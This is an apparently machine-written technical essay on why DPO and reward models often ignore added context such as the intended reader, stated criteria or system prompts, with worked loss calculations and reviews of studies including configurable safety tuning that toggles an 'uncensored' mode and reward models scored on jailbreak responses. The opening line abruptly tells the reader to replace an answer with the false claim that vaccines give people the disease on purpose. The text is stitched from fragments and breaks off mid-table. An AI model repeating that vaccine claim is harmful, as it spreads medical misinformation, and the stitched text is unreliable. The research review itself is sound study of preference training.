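**Context irrelevant.** Now replace the technical answer with the false claim that vaccines give people the disease on purpose. A should win for both readers, and the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[ -\log \sigma(a+b) - \log \sigma(a-b) \big]$$

For any value of $a$, the loss is lowest at $b = 0$. With $a = 2$, for example, the loss is 0.127 at $b = 0$ and 0.181 at $b = 1$, because the smaller margin raises one reader's loss more than the larger margin lowers the other's. DPO therefore fits the same preference for both readers, which is correct for this pair.

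A model can lower the DPO loss without learning to use an added instruction if general response quality predicts the label in nearly every pair. The Delta Learning pairs used for Olmo 3 are close to this case, since the label depends only on which model wrote the response. The larger model may also follow instructions better, so the pairs probably contain some information about context, but general quality predicts the same labels.

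**Context rarely decisive.** Suppose the immunologist appears in 10% of the prompts and B is chosen there. A policy that ignores the reader does best with $a = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$, where the loss is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.325$$

This is more than half of the possible reduction from 0.693, and the policy orders 90% of the training pairs correctly. A developer who watched only the average loss and accuracy would probably think the run had gone well, even though the policy orders the pairs incorrectly for every immunologist.

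**Mirrored pairs.** With equal numbers of children and immunologists, a policy that ignores the reader has a loss of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[ -\log \sigma(a) - \log \sigma(-a) \big]$$

With $b = 0$, the loss has its minimum of 0.693 at $a = 0$, where training started, and a preference for either A or B raises it. Increasing $b$ lowers the loss, to 0.127 at $b = 2$. Pitis and colleagues built their dataset of criteria and scenarios on this principle, so that only the context predicts the label.

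### What pooling does to hidden context

A 70 to 30 split among annotators is not extreme. If every pair split them that way, two annotators picked at random would agree 58% of the time. The agreement rate of roughly 65% that Pitis and colleagues cite corresponds to a split of about 77 to 23. This comparison is rough because the split varies between real pairs.

With just two responses, pooling the annotators' choices makes the majority's choice the winner. With more responses the outcome is less obvious. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks the responses by their Borda count, named after a well-known voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response:

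$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

where $N$ is the number of responses and $P$ averages over all the hidden contexts. The reason is fairly simple. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its opponents, matches the win rate in the data. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must follow the order of the Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between uniformly random pairs and a reward function that can take any value, and it includes a small penalty on large rewards so that a minimum always exists.

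*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to DPO. With enough data, the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count that weights each competing response by how often it appears in the dataset.

One of their examples has three equally common types of user, who want summaries of different lengths.

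| User type | Reward for short | Reward for medium | Reward for long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks it first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the pooled annotators prefer medium to short about 50.3% of the time, and medium to long equally often. A policy trained on these labels would shift towards a length that two of the three types of annotator don't much like. If the prompts had included the length each annotator wanted, the same judgements could have taught the policy to write all three lengths.

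DPO's ranking can also depend on how often each response appears in the data. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two types of user disagree about which of two responses is best, and a third response is rare. Increasing the third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even though no user's preferences have changed. More data would not remove the effect. Average reward across users, which Shirali and colleagues consider the correct objective, gives the same ranking at both shares.

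Borda counts also don't reflect how much a choice matters to each person. In the college-admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant has a high average value because it helps low-income students a great deal and inconveniences the others only slightly, but it still loses the comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about DPO from other research: if groups of annotators have systematically different preferences, comparisons of two responses may not be enough to separate the groups, and developers may need rankings of three responses or other richer feedback.

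Not all hidden context causes this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling ranks responses by their average value when the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on that noise. An annotator's occasional tiredness may act like such noise, but having a particular reader in mind does not, because it shifts the scores of plain and technical answers in opposite directions.

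They tested the effect on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements by training three reward models, one on the helpfulness judgements, one on the harmlessness judgements, and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The experiment used reward models rather than DPO, but it shows that training on the combined data produced a compromise between two criteria that the annotators had applied separately. Training on one criterion alone did not solve the problem, because the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness (49.5%).

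The developers of that dataset knew which instruction each annotator had received. Adding that instruction to the training prompt makes the hidden context explicit. A policy that uses the instruction then has a lower loss, at least where the two criteria disagree.

### Why training favours the context-free part

A policy that learns the reversal fits the pairs in the constant dataset exactly as well as one that ignores the reader, and it fits the pairs in the rarely decisive dataset better. Training may still produce a context-free preference, because gradient descent learns some features faster than others.

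A small model makes this concrete. Suppose training adjusts two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the margins are

$$m(c_{\text{child}}) = u + s v, \qquad m(c_{\text{expert}}) = u - s v$$

so that $a = u$ and $b = s v$. The number $s$ is the strength of the context feature. It is small if naming a different reader changes the model's internal representation only slightly. A gradient step changes $v$ in proportion to $s$, and each change in $v$ is multiplied by $s$ again when it reaches $b$. For the same slope of the loss, $b$ therefore changes $s^2$ times as fast as $a$. At $s = 0.1$, that is a hundredth of the speed.

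In the constant dataset, the slope is always the same for $a$ and $b$. If training starts at zero and stops when $a + b = 2$, it will reach $a \approx 1.98$ and $b \approx 0.02$. The immunologist's margin is then 1.96 in favour of the plain answer, almost the same as the child's. The labels do not require this result, which occurs only because $a$ grows faster.

When the context is decisive in 10% of pairs, raising $a$ helps with the child's 90% but hurts with the immunologist's 10%. Every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, so the net slope for $a$ is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.40$. Raising $b$ helps with both kinds of pair, so its slope is 0.50. At $s = 0.1$, the first step still changes $a$ by 80 times as much as $b$.

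By the time $a$ reaches $\ln 9$, the weight on the child's pairs has fallen to 0.1 and the weight on the immunologist's pairs has risen to 0.9. The child's pairs then contribute 0.09 to the slope for $b$, down from 0.45, and the immunologist's contribute 0.09, up from 0.05, so the total has fallen from 0.50 to 0.18. The pairs that the policy gets wrong keep pushing it to use the context, and with unlimited training it would learn the reversal. But with small steps, this takes about 200 times as long as $a$ takes to get halfway to $\ln 9$. DPO runs can be short; Limite 1B's lasted 140 updates.

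This is a form of gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which argues that the most frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. In its example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs learned the light intensity of the images and failed to learn features such as whiskers, although these were still in the data. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same effect when one feature is stronger than another. Once the network can classify an example using the stronger feature, that example contributes too little to the gradient for the network to learn the weaker one.

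The paper demonstrates this with points in two dimensions. A small network used both dimensions when no straight line separated the two classes. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training and several standard remedies did not change this. The paper also proves that when two features overlap slightly across examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces how much the network learns from the weaker one.

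The proof treats a very wide network as approximately linear, and the experiments are on ordinary classification. DPO's loss has the same logistic form, so the mechanism should apply, but the theorem does not establish how large the effect is in a language model. The effect is probably strongest when quality and context predict the same labels. Suppose the chosen response is better written and follows the instruction more closely. If the policy first learns to favour better writing and reaches a margin of 4, the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.018, which leaves very little gradient for learning to follow the instruction.

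*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) provides more direct evidence about DPO. Im and Li trained the final layer of Llama-2-7B so that the model would say whether it would make a given statement, such as one expressing a political view or a personality trait. For each trait, "Yes" was the chosen response for 500 statements and "No" for another 500. If we treat the statement as the context, these examples have the structure of mirrored pairs, because the two responses stay the same and the statement determines which one is chosen.

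Im and Li measured how far apart the model's internal representations of the two groups of statements were before training. The loss fell faster for traits with a larger separation. When they trained on two traits at once, it fell faster for the trait with higher priority under their theory, and the gap grew with the difference in priority. Their formula for priority follows from the first gradient step, which moves the weights in the average direction of all the traits, so traits with a large separation influence it most. This setup, with one-word answers and a single trainable layer, is far from full DPO training, but the results suggest that an instruction which barely changes the model's representation will take longer to learn, even when the labels depend on it completely.

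Mirrored pairs help because the slopes for $a$ from the two readers cancel at the start, so $a$ stays at zero and only $b$ grows. In the two-weight model, the margins have the right signs from the first step for any $s$ above zero, although they grow slowly when $s$ is small.

The strength of context features in a real model will vary with the instruction. Pretraining data includes a lot of text written for children and for specialists, so a pretrained model probably represents "the reader is ten years old" quite strongly. An unusual company rule, or one sentence in a long user profile, may have a much weaker effect. *Gradient Starvation* also notes that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting when the dominant feature is reliable outside the training data. Good writing is usually a reliable feature, but ignoring the weaker ones harms users whose instructions go against the usual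 preference.

### Reward models have the same limit

These limits also apply to RLHF, because its reward models train on the same loss. If a separate reward model's scores replace the implicit rewards in the five datasets, every loss in the table stays the same. A reward model trained on the pairs without context learns the same difference of 0.847 between A and B, and the best RLHF policy at $\beta = 0.1$ then multiplies the odds by the same 4,780. Switching from DPO to RLHF on the same pairs would therefore not supply the missing information about context.

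The gradient also shrinks in reward model training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the weight of a pair in this training as $1 - \sigma(\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores. This equals $\sigma(-\Delta r)$, the same function that DPO applies to its margin.

Mao and colleagues argue that a reward model's loss falls whenever the gap between the chosen and rejected scores grows, which can happen even if the model ignores the prompt completely. They divide the gap into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the responses, and a prompt-related part. They choose the prompt-free part so that subtracting it makes the model's average preference over prompts exactly even. For two equally likely contexts, the prompt-free part is $a$ and the prompt-related part is $\pm b$. When they swapped the prompts in the training data of one published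 reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, the gaps stayed centred on their original values.

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call the equivalent problem in image-and-text models trained with DPO "unconditional preference". They suggest that models trained with DPO may also ignore other parts of an input, but their evidence concerns images, which reach the model through a separate encoder. A written instruction is made of text tokens, like the rest of the prompt, so it may be easier for a text model to use.

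Reward models can also pick up some sensitivity to instructions despite the loss. *RMGAP* (2026) tests them on sets of four responses in different styles, each suited to a different prompt. For instance, one prompt might ask for a definition of armed robbery in precise legal language, and another for a definition to use in a safety workshop with teenagers. A model with a purely context-free preference would rank the four responses the same way under every prompt, so it could put the right one first for only one prompt in four. Two recent models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family averaged 68% and 70%.

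## What do experiments show about whether preference-trained models use their context?

One way to test whether DPO uses part of the context is to train one model with that part and another without it. Wang and colleagues did this with images. They trained one copy of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that takes images and text as input, on 10,000 preference pairs in which every question refers to an image. They trained another copy on the same pairs with all the images removed.

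### DPO with and without images

Wang and colleagues used DPO to train two copies of a model, one with images and one without. They compared the copies on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about images for which GPT-4 marks each answer from 0 to 6. The copy trained without images scored about the same as the other or slightly higher. They conclude that the copy trained with images had learned preferences between texts and neglected the images.

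The similar scores could have another explanation. DPO with images raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28. When training has so little effect, two versions of it will probably produce similar scores on a 96-question test, whatever the models have learned.

Other results from the same study strengthen this conclusion. Adding more preference pairs did not improve DPO's score. With a larger model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, DPO lowered the score from 2.19 to 2.14 and raised the hallucination rate (the share of answers with claims that the image does not support) from 57% to 65%. A modified loss that also compares images raised Bunny's score to 2.96 with the same 10,000 pairs, so the images probably contained useful information that ordinary DPO had missed.

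The experiment measures what the images contributed to training, so it doesn't show that the trained model ignores an image when it answers a question. Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO may make this more likely, and they give examples in which Bunny accepts a false description of the image in the user's question. But on the benchmark's questions with false premises, Bunny already did badly before DPO, scoring 0.83, and did slightly better after it, scoring 1.50.

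### How much a caption changes the margin

Ko and colleagues looked at the margins themselves. Each of their training examples contains an image, a question, an accurate caption and two descriptions of the image, of which the rejected one contains a hallucination. After training, they computed the margin between the two descriptions with the caption and again without it. They call the difference the contextual preference gain (CPG):

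$$\mathrm{CPG} = m(v, q, c) - m(v, q)$$

Here $v$ is the image, $q$ the question and $c$ the caption. If a policy's margin is 2 with the caption and 1.5 without it, its CPG is 0.5.

Ko and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2-VL-Instruct-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, for one pass over about 12,000 pairs, and measured CPG on 2,000 of them. The values clustered near zero. The same happened with SimPO, a related method that uses no reference model, and RDPO, another that corrects for response length. They call this context blindness.

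That name is too strong for what CPG measures. Both margins measure change from the reference model, so CPG does too. Let $G$ be the amount by which adding the caption raises the log-odds of the chosen description over the rejected one:

$$G_\pi = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid v,q,c)}{\pi(y_l \mid v,q,c)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid v,q)}{\pi(y_l \mid v,q)}, \qquad \mathrm{CPG} = \beta\,(G_{\pi_\theta} - G_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})$$

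A CPG near zero means that preference training added little to whatever use the model already made of the caption. For example, if the caption multiplies the odds of the accurate description by 150 both in the reference model and after training, CPG is zero even though the caption has a large effect. CPG values also look small because they are multiplied by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Ko and colleagues used, a CPG of 0.1 means that training multiplied the caption's effect on the odds by 2.7.

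A CPG of zero would not necessarily be a fault here, because the accurate description is better with or without the caption, and the model has the image in both cases. A policy that reads images well could have a large margin both times. The vaccine example is different because the preference there has to reverse.

Ko and colleagues base their case that low CPG matters on a correlation across several models. Models with a higher CPG hallucinated less on Object HalBench and AMBER, two benchmarks that test whether descriptions match their images. This correlation does not show that raising CPG reduces hallucination, and some of their other results are evidence against a simple causal link. The table gives the percentage of responses with hallucinations (lower is better).

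| Training | LLaVA-7B, Object HalBench | Qwen-2B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-7B, AMBER | Qwen-2B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 52.7 | 16.1 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| DPO without captions | 27.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 39.9 |
| DPO with captions | 5.9 | 2.5 | 14.9 | 17.5 |
| DPO with captions and a loss term that rewards CPG | 5.9 | 3.5 | 15.0 | 18.6 |

Adding captions to the DPO training prompts more than halved Qwen's rate on both benchmarks, although its CPG stayed near zero. The captions may have made it easier to tell which description was accurate, and the policy may then have learned a preference that it applies with or without a caption. LLaVA's rate fell further, from 27.4% to 5.9% on Object HalBench, but the CPG distributions are only for Qwen, so LLaVA's CPG may have been higher.

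Randomly masking the captions during DPO training also had a large effect. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 2.5% to 9.6% at a masking probability of 0.3, and to 13.0% at 0.5. Both rates are higher than the 6.0% for DPO without captions.

The last row of the table is the most direct test of the causal claim. Rewarding a higher CPG, with no other change, did not change LLaVA's hallucination rate on Object HalBench and made Qwen's slightly worse. Ko and colleagues' full method, which adds another term, reduced hallucination in both models. CPG may be part of the explanation, but raising it does not seem to be enough to reduce hallucination.

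### Reward models on responses that swap places

Text allows a stricter test, based on preference reversals. Pitis and colleagues built their Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset of criteria and scenarios for this test. They generated the mirrored pairs with GPT-4 Turbo, using a long series of prompts. The dataset has 10,167 paired examples for training and 1,000 for testing, and no prompt appears in both sets.

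The labels seem reliable. Human judges agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% of those for scenarios, in a check of 100 examples of each. To get this agreement, Pitis and colleagues accepted that the right choice would be fairly easy for anyone who considers the context.

They tested ordinary reward models and language models acting as judges. Without the context, every model scored close to 50%, as it should. The table gives accuracy with the context for six of the models. The last column comes from Multifaceted Bench, another research group's dataset, in which the context is a system prompt.

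| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B (reward model) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM 7B (reward model) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Prometheus-2 7B (judge trained on criteria) | 79.9% | 67.5% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (judge) | 85.0% | 74.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct (judge) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

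UltraRM and Mistral RM, two general reward models with no special training on added context, both chose correctly in about 87% of cases when a criterion named the wanted feature. Evidently, a model trained on ordinary preference pairs can still take instructions into account. Ordinary pairs probably teach some of this ability, because ordinary prompts often contain requests about style or content.

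Accuracy fell when the model had to infer the wanted feature from a scenario, and fell again with system prompts. Part of the second drop may come from the data, because Multifaceted Bench was not designed to make preferences reverse and its labels may be less clear.

User profiles were also hard. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write five profiles and label the test set from each user's point of view. UltraRM agreed with these labels 74.6% of the time and Mistral RM 70.7%. When GPT-4 Turbo scored each response separately, it agreed with its own labels only 73.8% of the time, so the labels must be quite noisy.

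These accuracies are averages over contexts and do not say how often a model reversed its preference. Let $p_2$ be the share of response pairs that the model orders correctly in both contexts, and $p_0$ the share that it gets wrong in both. If the two contexts are equally common in the test,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_2 - p_0)$$

GPT-4 Turbo scored 74.8% on scenarios, about what it would score if it reversed its preference correctly on half the pairs and kept the same preference on the rest. The true share of correct reversals is between about 50% and 75%, because each pair it got wrong in both contexts must be offset by an additional pair it got right in both.

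Pitis and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 3 that had only been pretrained. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% with criteria, compared with 92.5% for the Instruct version. Post-training as a whole therefore seems to improve the use of context, at least for judging. The comparison doesn't isolate the preference stage, and some of the gain may come from the Instruct model handling the task's format better.

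Preference Bench, an earlier dataset with criteria, shows why matched pairs are necessary. UltraRM scored 91.0% on it with the criteria and 88.8% without them, so a model can do well on this dataset while barely using the criteria.

### Instructions that go against general quality

The same reward models did much worse when instructed to set aside their usual standards. Pitis and colleagues added two unusual criteria to 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Under the "nonsense" criterion, the user wants a nonsensical response and a random rating. Under the "negative" criterion, the user wants bad examples, so poor responses should get higher ratings.

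The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the original human choice. A model that follows the nonsense criterion should agree on about 50% of pairs. One that follows the negative criterion should reverse its default choices, so GPT-4 Turbo should drop from 72% to 28%.

| Model | No criterion | Nonsense | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
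| Mistral RM 7B | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 70.6% | 68.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.7% | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% |

UltraRM mostly kept its default judgement under both criteria, as did the smaller Llama model under the negative one. The two large judges reversed their judgement on many pairs, but not on every pair where they should have. The results also depend on the data. On Preference Bench, the negative criterion cut UltraRM's agreement from 88.8% to 46.7%, while the smaller Llama model stayed at 86.5%, close to its default of 88.3%.

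The nonsense criterion is harder to interpret because it contains two requests. A model that follows the request for nonsense might favour the worse response and score well below 50%. This may explain why the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 28.9% on Chatbot Arena.

UltraRM was right 88% of the time on the reversal data but hardly reacted to a blunt request for bad answers. Splitting the margin into a context-free part $a$ and a context-dependent part $b$ suggests why. In the reversal data, each response suits one of the two contexts and neither is likely to be much better in general, so $a$ is close to zero and even a small $b$ is enough to reverse the preference. In Chatbot Arena, one response is often better regardless of context, so $a$ is large and the same $b$ only reduces the margin. High accuracy on balanced pairs therefore does not guarantee that a model will follow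 an instruction that conflicts with its general preferences.

This account is an inference, since Pitis and colleagues did not measure $a$ and $b$. The two criteria are also very unlike normal requests, and a reward model's training data may have contained nothing similar. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

### Training on pairs with and without criteria

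A more controlled comparison would use the same loss and starting model and change only whether the training pairs come with criteria. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this in *Omni-Reward*. They used the Bradley–Terry loss to train a general model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, into a reward model that handles text, images, video and audio.

Their training data has two parts. The first is 248,000 ordinary preference pairs from existing datasets, 50,000 of them text only. For the second, they took existing pairs and had GPT-4o write a system-prompt instruction that favours one of the two responses, and label that response as preferred. Three other models then checked the labels, which left 69,000 pairs, 24,000 of them text only.

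For the test, three doctoral students wrote criteria by hand and judged each pair of responses against them. Pairs of text responses have 2.7 criteria on average, and the preferred response can differ from one criterion to the next. Jin and colleagues dropped examples with vague or overly specific criteria and those on which the annotators disagreed. Of the 3,725 remaining examples, 417 are text-only. The table gives accuracy on these, excluding ties.

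| Training | Accuracy on text |
|---|---|
| None (MiniCPM-o-2.6 as a judge) | 74.0% |
| Ordinary pairs only | 62.3% |
| Ordinary pairs and pairs with criteria | 85.8% |

Training on ordinary preference pairs made the model worse at applying a stated criterion than it was before preference training. Adding pairs with stated criteria raised accuracy by more than 23 points. One would expect this from the loss.

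The change of output format may explain part of the drop below the starting model, since MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave its verdict in words and the trained versions output a score. Most of the ordinary pairs also involve images or video, which may not prepare a model well for judging text. The comparison between the two trained versions is cleaner, although the second was also trained on more data.

The benefit varied across tasks. In judging generated images, with ties included, ordinary pairs alone gave 59.1% and the full data gave 58.4%. Preferences about images may agree more across criteria, or the 17,000 image pairs with written instructions may have been too easy to fit without using the instructions. Jin and colleagues' figures do not show which explanation is correct.

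### DPO models on text

*RMGAP* tests 24 models, two of which are text models trained with DPO (Zephyr-7B-Beta and an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3). The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses and is larger and more varied than Pitis and colleagues' test set. The responses in each set differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and their style profiles must be at least a minimum distance apart.

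A language model wrote the prompts. It saw all four responses together and wrote one request for each that only that response would suit. Each request was paraphrased twice to test whether the wording matters. The final set has 13,164 prompts. Two language models reviewed the examples, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%.

| Model | Accuracy on pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
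| Ignoring the request | 50% | 25% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta (DPO) | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B (reward model) | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B (judge that ranks all four) | 69.8% | 49.3% |

Both DPO models were only a little better than a model that ignores the request. Each pair of responses appears with one request that suits the first response and another that suits the second, so the formula for matched pairs also applies. For the DPO version of Tülu 3, the share of pairs ordered correctly under both requests was 11 percentage points higher than the share ordered wrongly under both. For the reward model from the same family, the difference was 25 points, and for the Skywork model it was 40.

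The two DPO models ranked the four responses identically under all three phrasings of a request in 56% and 59% of cases, compared with 58% for the Skywork model and only 16% for the Qwen3 judge, although the judge's accuracy was almost the same as Skywork's. Stability isn't evidence of attention to the request, because a model that ignored the request completely would give the same ranking every time. The DPO models were much less stable than that. Their scores changed with the wording of the prompt, but the changes were only weakly related to the style the user wanted.

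Tülu 3 may write in the style a user asks for even if it scores low on this test. The usual way to use a DPO model as a judge is to compute its implicit reward. If *RMGAP* did this, the scores leave out everything the reference model could already do, for the same reason that CPG does. If the reference model already matched its style to the request very well, DPO would have little to add, and the implicit reward might rank the responses almost at random. Finding out how the model behaves with users would require collecting its own answers to the tailored prompts and comparing them with the reference model's.

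Ko and colleagues also trained a text model, Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B, but the "context" they removed here was the user's entire question. They reported how often the model's answers beat a baseline, so the result provides little evidence about whether DPO teaches a model to use an added instruction.

*RMGAP*'s scores for Zephyr and Tülu 3 are therefore the only direct evidence here about DPO on text. The no-image experiment and the CPG measurements tested DPO on models that receive an image as well as text, while Pitis and colleagues and Jin and colleagues studied text reward models and judges. Reward models train on a loss of the same form, so it is reasonable to expect DPO to respond in the same direction when criteria are included in the training pairs, though the effect could well be smaller. Lin and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than an explicit reward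 model trained on the same pairs, and the gap between the two Tülu 3 models is consistent with that finding.

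## Can training pairs that reverse with the instruction solve the problem?

Mirrored pairs keep the DPO loss and change only the training data. For the vaccine question, the two training examples are:

| Context in the prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The reader is ten years old | A (plain) | B (technical) |
| The reader is an immunologist | B (technical) | A (plain) |

A policy that ignores the reader cannot lower its loss on these two examples. But the examples don't show that some preferences hold for every reader. A developer could therefore add two more. In both, the rejected response is the false claim that vaccines give people the disease on purpose. The chosen response is A for the child and B for the immunologist.

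### Swapping the label between system prompts

Gallego (2024), in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, used mirrored pairs to make a model's safety behaviour adjustable. A language model first answers a request without restrictions ($y_0$), then criticises its answer and rewrites it as a safe one ($y_1$). One system prompt, $s_1$, describes a helpful assistant that avoids illegal or harmful content. The other, $s_0$, describes an uncensored assistant. Gallego assumes that the two prompts reverse the preference exactly:

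$$\hat p_\theta(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x, s_1) = 1 - \hat p_\theta(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x, s_0) = \hat p_\theta(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x, s_0)$$

Each pair of responses therefore provides two training examples, and the developer needs no further responses or judgements. The formula means that the margins satisfy $m(s_1) = -m(s_0)$, so the context-free part $a$ is zero. This reflects how the developer wants the model to behave, not what people have been measured to prefer. If the safe answer is also better written, the mirrored example trains the model to prefer worse writing under $s_0$.

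Gallego tested two models on a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4 classified each response as safe or uncensored, and the table gives the percentage that matched the system prompt.

| Model | Safe prompt | Uncensored prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B, before training | 73% | 85% |
| OpenHermes 7B, DPO | 96% | 12% |
| OpenHermes 7B, mirrored pairs | 100% | 100% |
| SOLAR 10.7B, before training | 88% | 65% |
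| SOLAR 10.7B, DPO | 100% | 0% |
| SOLAR 10.7B, mirrored pairs | 100% | 96% |

The DPO baseline used the same responses but only the safe system prompt, so its context was constant. Both models learned to give the safe answer under either prompt. One would expect this context-free preference from such data if the context feature is weak. This result is better evidence about DPO on text than the benchmark scores of Zephyr and Tülu 3, because Gallego measured what the models write.

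Mirroring turns each pair of responses into two training examples, and Gallego does not report matching the baseline's amount of training. I doubt this explains the result, since more examples with the safe prompt would be unlikely to teach the baseline to answer differently under the other prompt.

A second experiment added data in which the model plays a character or answers as an honest assistant. The mirrored models matched the uncensored prompt 92% and 96% of the time, while the DPO models stayed at 12% and 0%. The untrained SOLAR model scored 38% in this experiment and 65% in the first, so single scores can vary a lot between evaluations, but the gap between the two training methods is much larger than this variation. After mirrored training, the average score on four general benchmarks was unchanged or slightly higher.

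With only two system prompts, though, a model could pass this test by learning a switch that reacts to the word "uncensored".

### From two settings to graded ones

In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025), Gallego extends the method to writing style and to more than two levels. The data come from a teacher model, a capable model whose outputs train a smaller one:

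1. The developer writes a rubric, which is a detailed description of how to score one quality of a response.
2. The teacher receives the rubric, a writing task and a target score, and writes a response meant to earn that score.
3. The teacher summarises each combination of rubric and score as a system prompt of two or three sentences.
4. Two responses with different target scores become two DPO examples. Each response is the chosen one under its own system prompt and the rejected one under the other.

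Under one rubric, unconventional writing scores higher. The system prompt for an extremely high-scoring film review calls for fragmented, illogical text, and the prompt for a low-scoring one calls for clear, conventional prose. The vaccine responses would fit the same scheme under a rubric for technical precision, with B written for a high score and A for a low one.

Gallego first checked that the teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could hit their target scores. A separate judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave their responses 14 and 23 points out of 100 when the target was low, and 96 and 98 when it was extremely high. The final dataset has 900 examples, built from four rubrics with three target scores each. If every pair appears in both directions, the dataset contains only 450 distinct pairs of responses.

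After the models had one pass of DPO over these examples, the same judge scored their responses. A response counted as correct if its score fell in the intended range: up to 40 for low, above 92.5 for extremely high, and anything in between for moderate. The table also gives the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the intended levels, where 1 means their orders match perfectly.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
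|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocinante-12B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Every model improved over the untuned baseline. However, the comparison doesn't include a model trained by DPO on the same responses with unmirrored labels, so how much the mirroring contributed is unknown.

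The models also followed the system prompts fairly well before tuning. Even the weakest got 52% of its responses right, whereas a model that ignored the prompts would get a third right, since the three targets are equally common. Phi-4's responses were in nearly the right order before training (0.92), and the order barely improved (0.93), although accuracy rose by nine points. Training may mostly have taught it to write more extreme versions of styles it could already tell apart, which matters because the top range is only 7.5 points wide.

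The test used the same twelve system prompts as the training data, so it measures how well the models learned those settings, not how they respond to a new instruction. A language model judged the outputs. Gallego did not show it the target score, which removes one source of bias, but it was scoring matters of taste and no human checked its scores.

### Rewriting the instruction to fit the response

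Real system prompts often contain many requirements, and a typical response satisfies only some of them. The usual way to build a preference pair is to choose the response that satisfies more. This can mislead the model, because the rejected response may satisfy a requirement that the chosen one violates. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built pairs this way from five sampled responses in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*. The chosen response did at least as well as the rejected one on every requirement in only 63% of pairs.

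The RPO method leaves the responses unchanged and edits the instruction. It reverses any requirement that the chosen response violates, so "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The chosen response then satisfies every requirement in the prompt.

Take three requirements for the vaccine question. A violates two of them and B violates two, so they tie on the usual count and ordinary DPO could not use the pair. RPO makes two examples from it:

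| Original requirement | Prompt in which A is chosen | Prompt in which B is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Use no technical terms | Use no technical terms | Use technical terms |
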